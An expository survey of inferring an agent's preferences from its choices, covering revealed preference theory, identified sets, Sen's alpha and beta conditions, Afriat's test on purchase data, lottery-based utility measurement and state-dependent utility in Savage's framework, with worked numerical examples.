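# Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices: what the evidence can be and what form the answer can take

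## What a preference-inference procedure takes in and gives out

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from evidence, most often its behaviour. The agent may be a shopper, an animal, a company or a computer program. Economists call the subject revealed preference and trace it to Paul Samuelson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, he proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Computer scientists know the subject mainly as inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In this approach, a program observes someone carrying out a task and computes a numerical goal that would account for the behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the machine-learning work with its counterpart in econometrics.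 They find that the two fields started separately but arrived at similar mathematics, and that both are hampered by the fact that many different preferences can account for the same behaviour.

*Choice and individual welfare* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2008) describes an observer who wants to give a friend a present. The friend takes x when the options are x and y, but takes y when the options are x, y and z. Perhaps the observer should give y, since the friend picked it from the larger selection, or perhaps x, since the friend picked it in the direct comparison. Chambers and Hayashi hold that the standard theory of revealed preference cannot determine which present to give, and that any ranking of x and y here is "an outside value judgment".

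A person can choose this way without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest whose host offers her the last apple in the fruit basket. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. If x is taking nothing, y is the apple and z is the orange, her choices are exactly the same as the friend's.

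### Choices, preferences and rewards

A *menu* is the set of options from which an agent chooses on one occasion. A *choice function* C describes only the agent's behaviour, by specifying which option or options the agent chooses from each menu. The friend's choices are C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}. A *preference relation* compares options in pairs, where x ≻ y means that the agent strictly prefers x to y, and x ∼ y means that it holds them equally good. The relation is *complete* if, for every pair, the agent either strictly prefers one option or holds the two equally good. It is *transitive* if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. A relation with both properties is a *ranking*. If the friend always takes the best option on the menu, no ranking produces these choices, because the first requires x ≻ y and the second requires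 y ≻ x.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that better options get higher numbers. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order serve equally well. If the sizes of the gaps matter too, it is cardinal. Suppose one agent has utilities 10, 9 and 0 for x, y and z, and another has 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the options x ≻ y ≻ z and, if they maximise utility, choose alike from every menu of sure things. Now suppose each can have either y for certain or a coin flip between x and z. If they value a gamble at its average utility, the coin flip is worth 5 to each, so the first agent chooses y and the second chooses the coin flip.

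Many choices come in sequences, where one action affects which options are open later. The usual description is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each step, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later, so that the agent values a whole course of behaviour at

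R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 12 one step from now is worth 10.8 today, and the agent will pass up a reward of 10 to wait for it. With γ = 0.8 it is worth only 9.6, and the agent takes the 10.

### The three parts of a procedure

An inference procedure is a function from data to outputs. To specify one, an observer must choose the kind of data it takes, the behavioural model that connects preferences to those data, and the type of output it gives.

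The kind of data a procedure takes in matters. Chambers and Hayashi record how frequently the agent picks each option in each situation, where a situation is a menu together with its presentation, such as the order in which the options appear. They use frequencies within a situation because raw counts can mislead. If the menu {x, y} comes up ten times while {y, z} and {x, z} come up once each, a procedure that counts how often the agent picks each option will tend to put x and y above z merely because z was seldom on offer. In other settings the data are whole policies, or comparisons between two courses of behaviour. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, starts every analysis by asking what an observer could learn from an endless supply of the kind of data at hand.

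The *behavioural model* is the observer's assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is a function f from reward functions to policies. If the agent's true reward function is R\*, the observer sees f(R\*), and with unlimited data ends up with some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). The simplest model has the agent always take the best option. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. On a single menu the agent chooses option a with probability

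exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over all options b on the menu, u is utility and β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If x has utility 1 and y has utility 0, an agent with β = 1 takes x about 73% of the time and one with β = 3 about 95%. No observer can do without some such assumption, since choices bear on preferences only through a view of how the one leads to the other. Lewbel makes the point for econometrics generally, including for purely experimental work.

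The output may be one ranking, a set of rankings, a ranking with gaps, or a probability distribution over preferences. Chambers and Hayashi require a complete and transitive ranking for every possible body of data, however inconsistent. They offer this ranking as a suitable stand-in for the person's welfare, without claiming that it is the person's true preference. A procedure that must return a ranking, one that may return a set, and one that returns a distribution will each respond differently to the friend's two choices.

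*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) similarly divides the input into a space of possible preferences, a "choice kernel" that turns preferences into choices, and a design that fixes which menus the agent faces. Separating the menus from the kernel is useful because an experimenter can often change the menus but never how the agent chooses from them.

### The identified set

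Suppose an agent has a strict ranking and takes the best option from any menu. It always takes x from {x, y, z} and never faces another menu. Two rankings fit this behaviour, x ≻ y ≻ z and x ≻ z ≻ y. They make up the *identified set*, the set of all preferences that would produce the observed data under the assumed behavioural model. Anything true of every preference in the set follows from the data and the model. In this case, x ≻ y and x ≻ z follow, but the ranking between y and z remains unknown. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives a definition of this form for agents who like mixtures at least as well as extremes. Under that definition, a strict preference for x over y is identified if every preference of this kind that fits the data ranks x above y.

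Economists speak of partial identification when the identified set has more than one member no matter how much data of the same kind the observer collects. In Lewbel's example, an economist observes the share of their budgets that households spend on food and wants to know the average share they spend on clothing. If food takes 30% on average, clothing takes between 0 and 70%. A larger sample would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range for clothing.

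The identified set depends on the kind of data and the behavioural model, not on which procedure the observer runs. If the set contains two rankings and a procedure returns only one, that result depends on something besides the data and the model. Stronger assumptions about behaviour shrink the set, and researchers disagree about how freely to make them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that reward-learning researchers have commonly added assumptions until only one reward function remained. They prefer to describe the ambiguity left under each set of assumptions, so that users can see what their data support. Lewbel reports a middle course, which is to find assumptions that would give a unique answer, then drop the least defensible one and see how much the set grows. This approach seems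 better when the assumptions concern human psychology, because it shows how much of the answer came from the data.

### Three ways to fail

An inference can go wrong because the observer has too little data, because two preferences would generate identical data, or because the behavioural model is wrong. These problems have different remedies, so an observer who mistakes one for another can waste a lot of effort.

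Having too little data is the least serious problem. Suppose an agent takes x 60% of the time if it prefers x to y, and 40% of the time if it prefers y. An observer who sees one choice and guesses that the agent prefers what it took will be wrong 40% of the time. If the observer sees 101 choices and guesses the option taken more often, the error rate falls to about 2%.

If two different preferences produce the same distribution of choices, observing more choices won't distinguish them. A Boltzmann-rational agent with utilities 1 and 0 for x and y behaves exactly like one with utilities 6 and 5, since only the difference affects the choice probabilities. Similarly, if an agent always takes x from {x, y, z}, its choices don't show how it ranks y and z. Lewbel therefore places identification before estimation, because if different preferences do not imply different distributions of data, no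 estimation method will converge on the true preferences in every case.

A wrong behavioural model can be hard to notice. Suppose an observer watches Erna at many dinners where the last apple is the only fruit, and assumes that she takes whatever she likes best. She declines the apple every time, although she would gladly eat one. The only strict ranking that fits her choices puts taking nothing above taking the apple, so the identified set has a single member and is still misleading. The observer would notice the error only if Erna took the apple when the basket also held an orange. No ranking fits both choices, so the identified set would then be empty. An empty set shows that the model is wrong, but not what should replace it.

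In Skalse and Abate's formal statement of this failure, a function g produces the data from the true reward function R\*, but the observer assumes a different function, f. The observer then settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*), and the question is how far R′ lies from R\*. For example, the agent with γ = 0.8 takes 10 now over 12 a step later. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is worth at most 10/0.9, or about 11.1, when it is 12. This error is small, but Skalse and Abate prove that in longer problems even a mild mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to new states, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They also doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human behaviour free of such mistakes, so in practice the useful question is which mistakes still leave R′ close to R\*.

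### Why more of the same data cannot help

When two preferences generate the same data, a short proof shows that this limits how well any procedure can infer an agent's preferences. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, give a version of it for an assistant that must infer a person's preferred action from an archive of that person's life.

Suppose two different preferences, A and B, lead to the same probability distribution over everything the observer could see. Consider any procedure, possibly randomized, that returns one preference, and let a and b be the probabilities that it returns A and B. These probabilities are the same whether A or B is true, because the data have the same distribution in both cases. The procedure cannot return both, so a + b ≤ 1. Its error rate is 1 − a if A is true and 1 − b if B is true. These rates add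 up to 2 − (a + b), which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of observations. Flipping a fair coin achieves it, with an error rate of one half whether A or B is true. A rule that always favours A, say because A is simpler, is never wrong if A is true and always wrong if B is true, so a preference for simple answers changes how the error is divided between the two cases but doesn't reduce the total.

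The result is the extreme case of a standard formula, which *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (Balakrishnan and Tong, 2020) presents as Le Cam's method. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the lowest average error anyone can achieve is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of data are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. For the agents who take x 60% and 40% of the time, one observation gives TV = 0.2 and hence the error of 40%. More observations push TV towards 1 unless the two distributions are identical, in which case TV stays at 0.

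The observer can handle this ambiguity by changing any one of the three parts of the procedure. The observer can collect another kind of data; Alpay and Alpay mention reliable statements by the person and deliberate interventions. A justified restriction on how the agent behaves, or on what it could want, may rule out A or B. Or the procedure can return both preferences instead of selecting one.

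### Predicting, acting for and judging

The observer often doesn't need to choose between A and B, because both lead to the same decision. Let g now stand for whatever the observer wants to compute from the preference, such as a forecast or a recommendation. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the ambiguity is harmless if g has the same value for every preference in the identified set, so whether an inference is good enough depends on what the observer wants to compute.

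Predicting what an agent will do in familiar circumstances may not require knowing its preferences. A program can learn which actions go with which states and copy them, which is called imitation learning. Preferences become useful when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that past sales could not show what a tax cut would do, so economists estimated what car owners wanted and computed how they would behave under other taxes. If several sets of preferences fit the observed choices, such a forecast is reliable only if they all predict the same behaviour in the new circumstances. Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless when the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where the agent was observed,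 but that nothing guarantees this in a new environment.

Someone acting on the agent's behalf needs to know only which available option the agent likes best. An assistant who knows only that x beats y and z can safely fetch x. If x runs out, the assistant needs to know how y compares with z, which can't be inferred from the choices from {x, y, z}. Rawat and Rust describe a large application of this type, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

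Judging welfare requires the most from the data, because whether a change does an agent more good than harm can depend on the sizes of gains and losses. The agents with utilities 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 make the same choices among sure things, but the second loses far more when y replaces x. Chambers and Hayashi cite economists who separate "decision utility", which governs what people choose, from "experienced utility", which is how well things go for them by their own standards. Even with unlimited choice data, an observer could infer decision utility without error and still be wrong about experienced utility.

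In the example of the friend's present, what the observer needs depends on the aim. To predict what the friend will take from {x, y} or from {x, y, z}, the observer can assume the friend will choose as before, without inferring a preference. To predict a choice from {y, z}, the observer needs a behavioural model that allows for the reversal. To buy the present, the observer has to compare x with y, and the two choices conflict on that pair. Chambers and Hayashi also point out that it is unclear whether a present of x counts as a choice from {x, y, z} or from {x}.

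## Choices from menus of options

The friend's two choices fit no ranking, and economists have worked out exactly which choices do. In 1938 Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and relying only on a condition on purchases. If a shopper buys A when B is affordable, the shopper must never buy B when A is affordable. This is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) describe what followed in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. With three or more goods, the weak axiom turned out to permit cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of any length and proved that a shopper who satisfies it behaves like someone maximising an ordinal utility function, which made the revised theory equivalent to the utility theory Samuelson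 had meant to replace.

Much of the difficulty came from the menus. A shopper's menu is a budget set, which contains everything a given sum will buy at given prices. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow let the menus be any finite sets of options, which made the proofs elementary, and Amartya Sen later found that menus of two and three options are enough for them.

### Alpha, beta and the ranking theorem

Sen split the weak axiom into two conditions. In both, C(A) is the set of options the agent is willing to choose from menu A, and it can contain more than one option.

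- *Alpha*: if the agent chooses x from a menu, it also chooses x from every smaller menu that still contains x.
- *Beta*: if the agent chooses both x and y from a menu, then from any larger menu it chooses both or neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates beta with restaurants. Some diners can reach three restaurants and would be happy with either X or Y. Then they learn that they have a car, which brings two more restaurants within reach. If X is still among their choices, Y must be too.

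The theorem applies to any choice function that covers every menu of two or three options, and possibly larger ones. Such a function satisfies both alpha and beta if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking for which C(A) is the set of top-ranked options in every menu A it covers. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, credit the result to Arrow, who stated it with the weak axiom.

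To prove this, let x ≽ y ("x is at least as good as y") mean that the agent chooses x from {x, y}, alone or together with y. The agent chooses something from every pair, so this relation is complete. For transitivity, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. If the agent chooses z from {x, y, z}, then by alpha it chooses z from {y, z}. It also chooses y there, so by beta it chooses y from {x, y, z}. By the same reasoning, if it chooses y from {x, y, z}, it also chooses x. The agent therefore always chooses x from the three options, possibly along with others, so by alpha it chooses x from {x, z}, which means x ≽ z. On larger menus, alpha ensures that the agent chooses only top-ranked options, and beta ensures that it chooses all of them.

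With complete data, the agent's choices from pairs determine its whole ranking, so the identified set has exactly one member. This result depends on the behavioural model, in which the agent notices every option on the menu and chooses the one it ranks highest.

The friend violates alpha by choosing y from {x, y, z} but rejecting y when the menu is only {x, y}. Beta does not apply, because the friend never chooses two options at once.

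*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives an example in which only beta fails. A traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. Offered all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea. This violates beta because Brussels and Korea are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only Korea remains acceptable once Amsterdam is added. If "both acceptable" meant "equally good", Amsterdam and Brussels would each be as good as Korea and therefore as good as each other, yet the traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels. The traveller may be unable to compare Korea with the European cities, but these choices alone do not establish that.

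Another of Schenone's examples shows why an observer should not rely on pairwise choices. Choosing between two fruits at a time, a shopper takes apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, treats bananas and kiwis alike, and puts dates last. These choices form a consistent ranking, but from all four fruits together the shopper would take either apples or dates. Schenone therefore replaces the weak axiom with two conditions. The first holds exactly when the pairwise choices form a ranking, and the second holds exactly when they correctly predict the choices from larger menus. An observer whose data violate the weak axiom can use these conditions to find out why.

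Alpha and beta together rule out most patterns of choice. Three options make four menus with at least two members. An agent that takes exactly one option from each menu can respond in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways, and only six of these come from a ranking. With four options there are 20,736 ways to respond, of which 24 come from a ranking.

One argument for expecting agents to be this orderly is that cyclic preferences cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dealer ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost. It is also about which preferences are wise to have. A collector who never meets such a dealer can keep her cyclic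 preferences without losing money, so an observer cannot rule them out on this ground.

### What a few choices leave open

Observers rarely see every pair and triple. Ten options already make 45 pairs and 120 triples.

Suppose there are four options, and the observer sees the agent take a from {a, b} and c from {c, d}, and nothing else. If the agent has a strict ranking, there were 24 possibilities beforehand, and six remain:

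- a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d
- a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b
- c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
- c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b
- c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b

The six rankings agree only on the two comparisons already observed. Option a is above d in five of them, but this would be evidence that the agent prefers a to d only if the observer had some reason to think the six about equally likely, and the two choices provide none. A third choice, from {b, c}, would leave only the first ranking if the agent takes b, but would leave the other five if it takes c.

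When data are sparse, choices can also satisfy both alpha and beta even though no ranking fits them. Suppose the agent takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, and never faces all three options together. Alpha and beta compare smaller menus with larger ones that contain them, and none of these pairs contains another, so the choices violate neither condition. If the agent did face {x, y, z}, any choice would violate alpha, because the agent rejects each option in one of the pairs.

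A test for incomplete data must therefore look for cycles directly. Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) was among the first works to treat choices from an arbitrary collection of menus. In Bossert and Suzumura's form of the test, option x is revealed at least as good as y if the agent chooses x from some menu that also contains y, and revealed strictly better if the agent rejects y from that menu. A complete and transitive ranking fits the data if and only if there is no chain of "at least as good" comparisons from x to y where y is also revealed strictly better than x. Part of the reasoning goes back to Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that any transitive strict ordering can be made complete by filling its gaps. Usually there are many ways to fill them, as with a, b, c and d.

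Assuming a ranking also saves data. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, but an observer who can rely on transitivity can sort the options with fewer than 600 comparisons. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024), the predominant method in machine learning is to have a program learn a function that predicts which of two options the person prefers, without assuming a ranking. Such a function can represent cyclic preferences, but the program needs a lot of data to learn regularities such as transitivity.

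### Purchases under a budget

Each purchase is one choice from an enormous menu, so a record of purchases is always sparse. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test such a record. On each occasion t, the observer sees a list of prices pₜ and the bundle qₜ (a list of quantities) that the shopper buys. The cost of bundle q at prices p is p·q. The bundle qₜ is revealed at least as good as any bundle that would have cost no more on that occasion, and strictly better than any that would have cost less.

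By Afriat's theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a continuous and increasing utility function can account for all the purchases if and only if the revealed comparisons contain no cycle with a strict comparison in it. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. "Increasing" means that more of any good is better. Without some such requirement, any purchases could be explained by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all bundles.

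Here is a record that fails the test.

| Prices | Cost of (4, 0) | Cost of (0, 4) | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 4 | (4, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 8 | (0, 4) |

On the first occasion the agent spends 8 on (4, 0), four units of the first good. For the same money it could have had (2, 4), which is (0, 4) plus two more units of the first good. So (4, 0) is at least as good as (2, 4), which is better than (0, 4). On the second occasion the agent spends 8 on (0, 4) when it could have had (4, 2), so by the same reasoning (0, 4) must be better than (4, 0). No increasing utility function is consistent with both choices. The agent buys more of whichever good is more expensive, and two purchases are enough to show that this model does not fit.

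If the purchases do pass, Afriat's method also constructs a utility function. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the steps. The observer looks for numbers φₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that

φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) for all s and t.

Such numbers exist exactly when the data satisfy GARP. The utility of any bundle q is then the smallest value of φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(q − qₜ) over all occasions t. If the shopper could have afforded q on occasion t, then q cost no more than qₜ, so pₜ·(q − qₜ) is zero or negative and the utility of q is at most φₜ. The inequalities guarantee that qₜ has utility φₜ, so no affordable bundle had higher utility than the one the shopper bought.

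Suppose the agent buys (0, 8) at prices (2, 1) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 2), choosing the cheaper good each time. Each bundle costs 8 when the agent buys it and 16 on the other occasion, so the agent could not afford either bundle when it bought the other. One utility function that fits these purchases assigns (m, n) the smaller of 2m + n and m + 2n, which makes both bundles worth 8. The function still fits if we add 4 to the first expression, which makes (0, 8) worth 12 and leaves (8, 0) at 8. It also fits if we add 4 to the second expression instead, which reverses these values. We therefore cannot tell from these purchases whether the agent prefers one of the bundles or is indifferent.

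More purchases at other prices would narrow the set of utility functions that fit, but some properties of utility can't be inferred from any finite record. Krishnamurthy points out that if any increasing utility function fits, then so does one that is continuous and concave, meaning roughly that mixtures are at least as good as extremes. A finite list of purchases can therefore never show that a shopper's true utility has jumps in it. The inferred utility is also only ordinal, so it ranks the options without measuring how strongly the shopper prefers one to another.

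The test also applies to agents other than human shoppers. Krishnamurthy's main example is a radar that adapts its signal to the aircraft it is tracking. The pilot's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. An observer can then check whether the radar is maximising anything before trying to estimate what.

### What lotteries add

Choices among sure things reveal only the order of an agent's utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found in 1944 that choices among lotteries also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps, if the agent satisfies certain conditions. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and two further axioms must hold:

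- *Continuity*: if x ≻ y ≻ z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, it also prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M when the remainder is some third lottery N in both cases.

Under these axioms there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. If u works, so does au + b for any a > 0 and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and units but agree on which of two temperature differences is larger.

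To measure the utility of y, an observer can set u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, which fixes a and b. The observer then offers the agent a choice between y for certain and a lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p. Suppose the agent takes y when p is 0.5, the lottery when p is 0.75, and y when p is 0.625. Then u(y) lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Further offers narrow the range, and if the agent is indifferent at p = 0.65, then u(y) = 0.65. On a scale where x is worth 70 and z is worth 20, y would be worth 52.5, which is still 65% of the way from z to x.

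The measured utilities predict how the agent will choose between lotteries it has never seen. Suppose the same procedure gives a fourth option, w, a utility of 0.2. A coin flip between y and w then has an expected utility of 0.425, so the agent should prefer it to a 40% chance of x with z otherwise, but not to a 45% chance. If the agent chooses differently, its choices violate one of the axioms.

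Of the two agents in the previous section, the one with utilities 10, 9, 0 is indifferent at p = 0.9 and the one with 10, 1, 0 at p = 0.1. But because each agent's zero and unit are arbitrary, the numbers do not show which of two agents would gain more from receiving x, and they do not measure pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that in this theory the preferences come first and the utility function only represents them. The method also requires the agent to believe the probabilities it is told.

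### How finely to describe the options

Each of these results depends on treating the y in {x, y} as the same option as the y in {x, y, z}. The friend's choices could be reasonable for several reasons, and in each case adding z changes something about y. For Erna, the apple was no longer the last fruit. Bossert and Suzumura quote an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. He switches to steak when he learns that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. He detests both, but he reasons that only good restaurants serve them and that a good restaurant will cook steak well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves when the host offers tea or cocaine.

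In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded from such cases that alpha and similar conditions cannot test consistency by themselves. He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's aims, values or norms.

Defenders of the ranking model usually answer by describing the options more fully. Brandt and Harrenstein, for instance, consider a modest guest who will not take the largest piece of cake. They suggest that the guest is choosing both a piece and what it leaves for the others. A ranking of options described this way may fit the guest's choices.

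However, this answer works for every possible pattern of choices. If the observer labels each option with the menu it came from, "y when z was on offer" and "y when z was not on offer" become two different options. Alpha restricts an agent only when one option appears on two menus, and now none does. The observer can always find a ranking that fits by putting every labelled option the agent chose in a top tier and all the others below. All 24 ways to respond to the menus from {x, y, z} now pass, where six did before. The identified set is never empty, but it does not restrict what the agent might choose from any menu it has not yet faced.

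The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in 1991 with the example of Maurice, which Filipović (2024) examines at length in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home as a coward counts as a different outcome from merely staying at home. Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. Distinguishing "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" from "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" turns Herb's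 cycle into a ranking in the same way.

Broome replies that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may give Maurice a good reason to care which alternative he turned down, so what seemed to be one option may be two. Herb has no such reason, so his preferences are still cyclic and he is irrational.

Filipović objects that this rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether the silliness makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it makes that outcome worse, which seems to depend on whether Maurice is entitled to treat the two as different. It is also unclear why Herb's hatred should not count if silliness does. Filipović would rather give up the fine distinctions and accept that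 rationality requires transitivity in some kinds of decision but not in others.

Even if Broome's rule can be made to work, Sen's main point still holds. Choices violate a condition such as alpha only relative to a view about which options are the same, and that view has to come from somewhere other than the choices. Bossert and Suzumura's own remedy also needs information beyond the choices. They let the observer list, for each menu, the options that a social norm forbids, and ask whether a ranking explains the agent's choices among the rest. If manners forbid taking the last fruit, Erna's choices fit a ranking with the apple above nothing. But if the observer could list any options at all, they could list every rejected option as forbidden, and then any choices would fit a ranking.

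An observer who wants to predict behaviour needs a somewhat different assumption from Broome's. If Herb hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available, a forecast of his purchases has to allow for that, however foolish it is. The observer needs to know which differences the agent responds to, and further choices can help to show this. If Erna also leaves the last pear and the last slice of cake, but takes a pear when there are two, then "the last one" is a useful description because it applies to menus she has not yet faced. The observer still has to assume that the last pear and the last apple are alike in the relevant way.

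## Separating preferences from beliefs and attention

The lottery method measures utilities because the observer announces the probabilities and the agent believes them, but usually nobody announces the probabilities. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, may think rain unlikely, or may have forgotten about the umbrella by the door. An observer who wants to know how much this person dislikes rain has to rule out the other two explanations.

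### Bets that reveal beliefs and utilities together

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how choices could reveal beliefs and utilities at the same time. In his theory, a *state* is a complete description of how the world might be. The agent does not know which state is the true one, unlike the agent in a Markov decision process, which sees what state it is in. An *act* gives an outcome for every state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, gives "wet" if it rains and "dry with free hands" if it doesn't. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the agent behaves as if it gave each state s a probability p(s) and each outcome a utility, and always preferred the act f with the higher value of

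Σ p(s)·u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. Only one set of probabilities fits, and the utilities are unique apart from their zero and unit.

To measure a belief, the observer offers the same prize on different events. An agent that would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. If the agent is indifferent between $100 if it rains and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of $100, its probability of rain is 0.3.

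This reasoning assumes that $100 is worth as much to the agent in the rain as in the sun. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility. Without it, the value of an act is Σ p(s)·u(s, f(s)), and choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. Suppose an agent thinks two states equally likely and has utilities u₁ in one and u₂ in the other. Another agent has probabilities ¼ and ¾, and utilities 2u₁ and ⅔u₂. They value every act alike, because

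½·u₁ + ½·u₂ = ¼·2u₁ + ¾·⅔u₂,

so they make the same choices from every menu of acts. The same adjustment works for any other probabilities q(s) above zero, if we multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). The choices still show how the agent ranks outcomes within a state, but they no longer show what it believes.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is completely paralysed by a neurological disease. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her. She is indifferent between a bet that pays $3 if he recovers and one that pays $1 if he does not, because both have an expected utility of 0.9 (0.1 × 3 × 3 and 0.9 × 1). An observer who assumes that a dollar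 is worth the same to her in either case (state-independent utility) will solve 3p = 1 − p and conclude that she gives him a 25% chance.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990, using bets paid in different currencies, that an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still seem to have two different beliefs. Suppose an investor cares about dollars and thinks it equally likely that a dollar will buy 100 yen or 200 yen next year. In dollar bets, the investor is indifferent between $1 in either state, so an observer infers probabilities of ½ and ½. In yen bets, the investor is indifferent between receiving 100 yen if a dollar buys 100 and receiving 200 yen if it buys 200, since each is worth a dollar. An observer who assumes that yen have a constant value infers ⅔ and ⅓. Both sets of bets satisfy the axioms, and each gives a unique probability. An observer therefore cannot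 tell from the bets and the axioms which prizes, if any, have the same value in every state.

Some theorists have replied that this is harmless, because the wrong probabilities and the wrong utilities together still predict the agent's choices. In the wife's case, the predictions even stay correct after new evidence, such as a test result. If the result is twice as likely when a patient is going to recover, it doubles both her true odds and the odds the observer attributes to her. But the predictions fail if her husband's doctors tell her that his chance of recovery is now 50% and she believes them. She would then give up $3 in the state where he stays paralysed for $1 in the state where he recovers, while the observer, who thinks she values money equally in both, expects her to give up only $1. Tsakas adds that people often want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting bets. An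 investor, for example, asks a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy, not to learn how the expert would bet. Savage conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it" for lack of a better theory.

### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas's solution is to offer bets on a *proxy*, something that is related to the state but that the agent does not care about once the state is known. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a promising drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows these chances but not which he received. She thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%.

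The observer first offers her bets on whether he had the drug or the placebo that pay only if he recovers. Money is worth three times as much to her on both sides of this bet, so the factor of three cancels. She thinks it 5% likely that he had the placebo and recovers, and 15% likely that he had the drug and recovers, so her bets show that if he recovers, she thinks it 25% likely that he had the placebo. Similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed give a figure of 56.25%. The observer also knows that the overall chance of the placebo is 50%. The weighted average of the two figures is 50% only if she gives recovery a probability of 20%. A quarter of this, 5%, goes with the placebo. Dividing 5% by the 50% chance of the placebo gives a 10% chance that he recovers if he had the placebo, which is what she believed before the trial.

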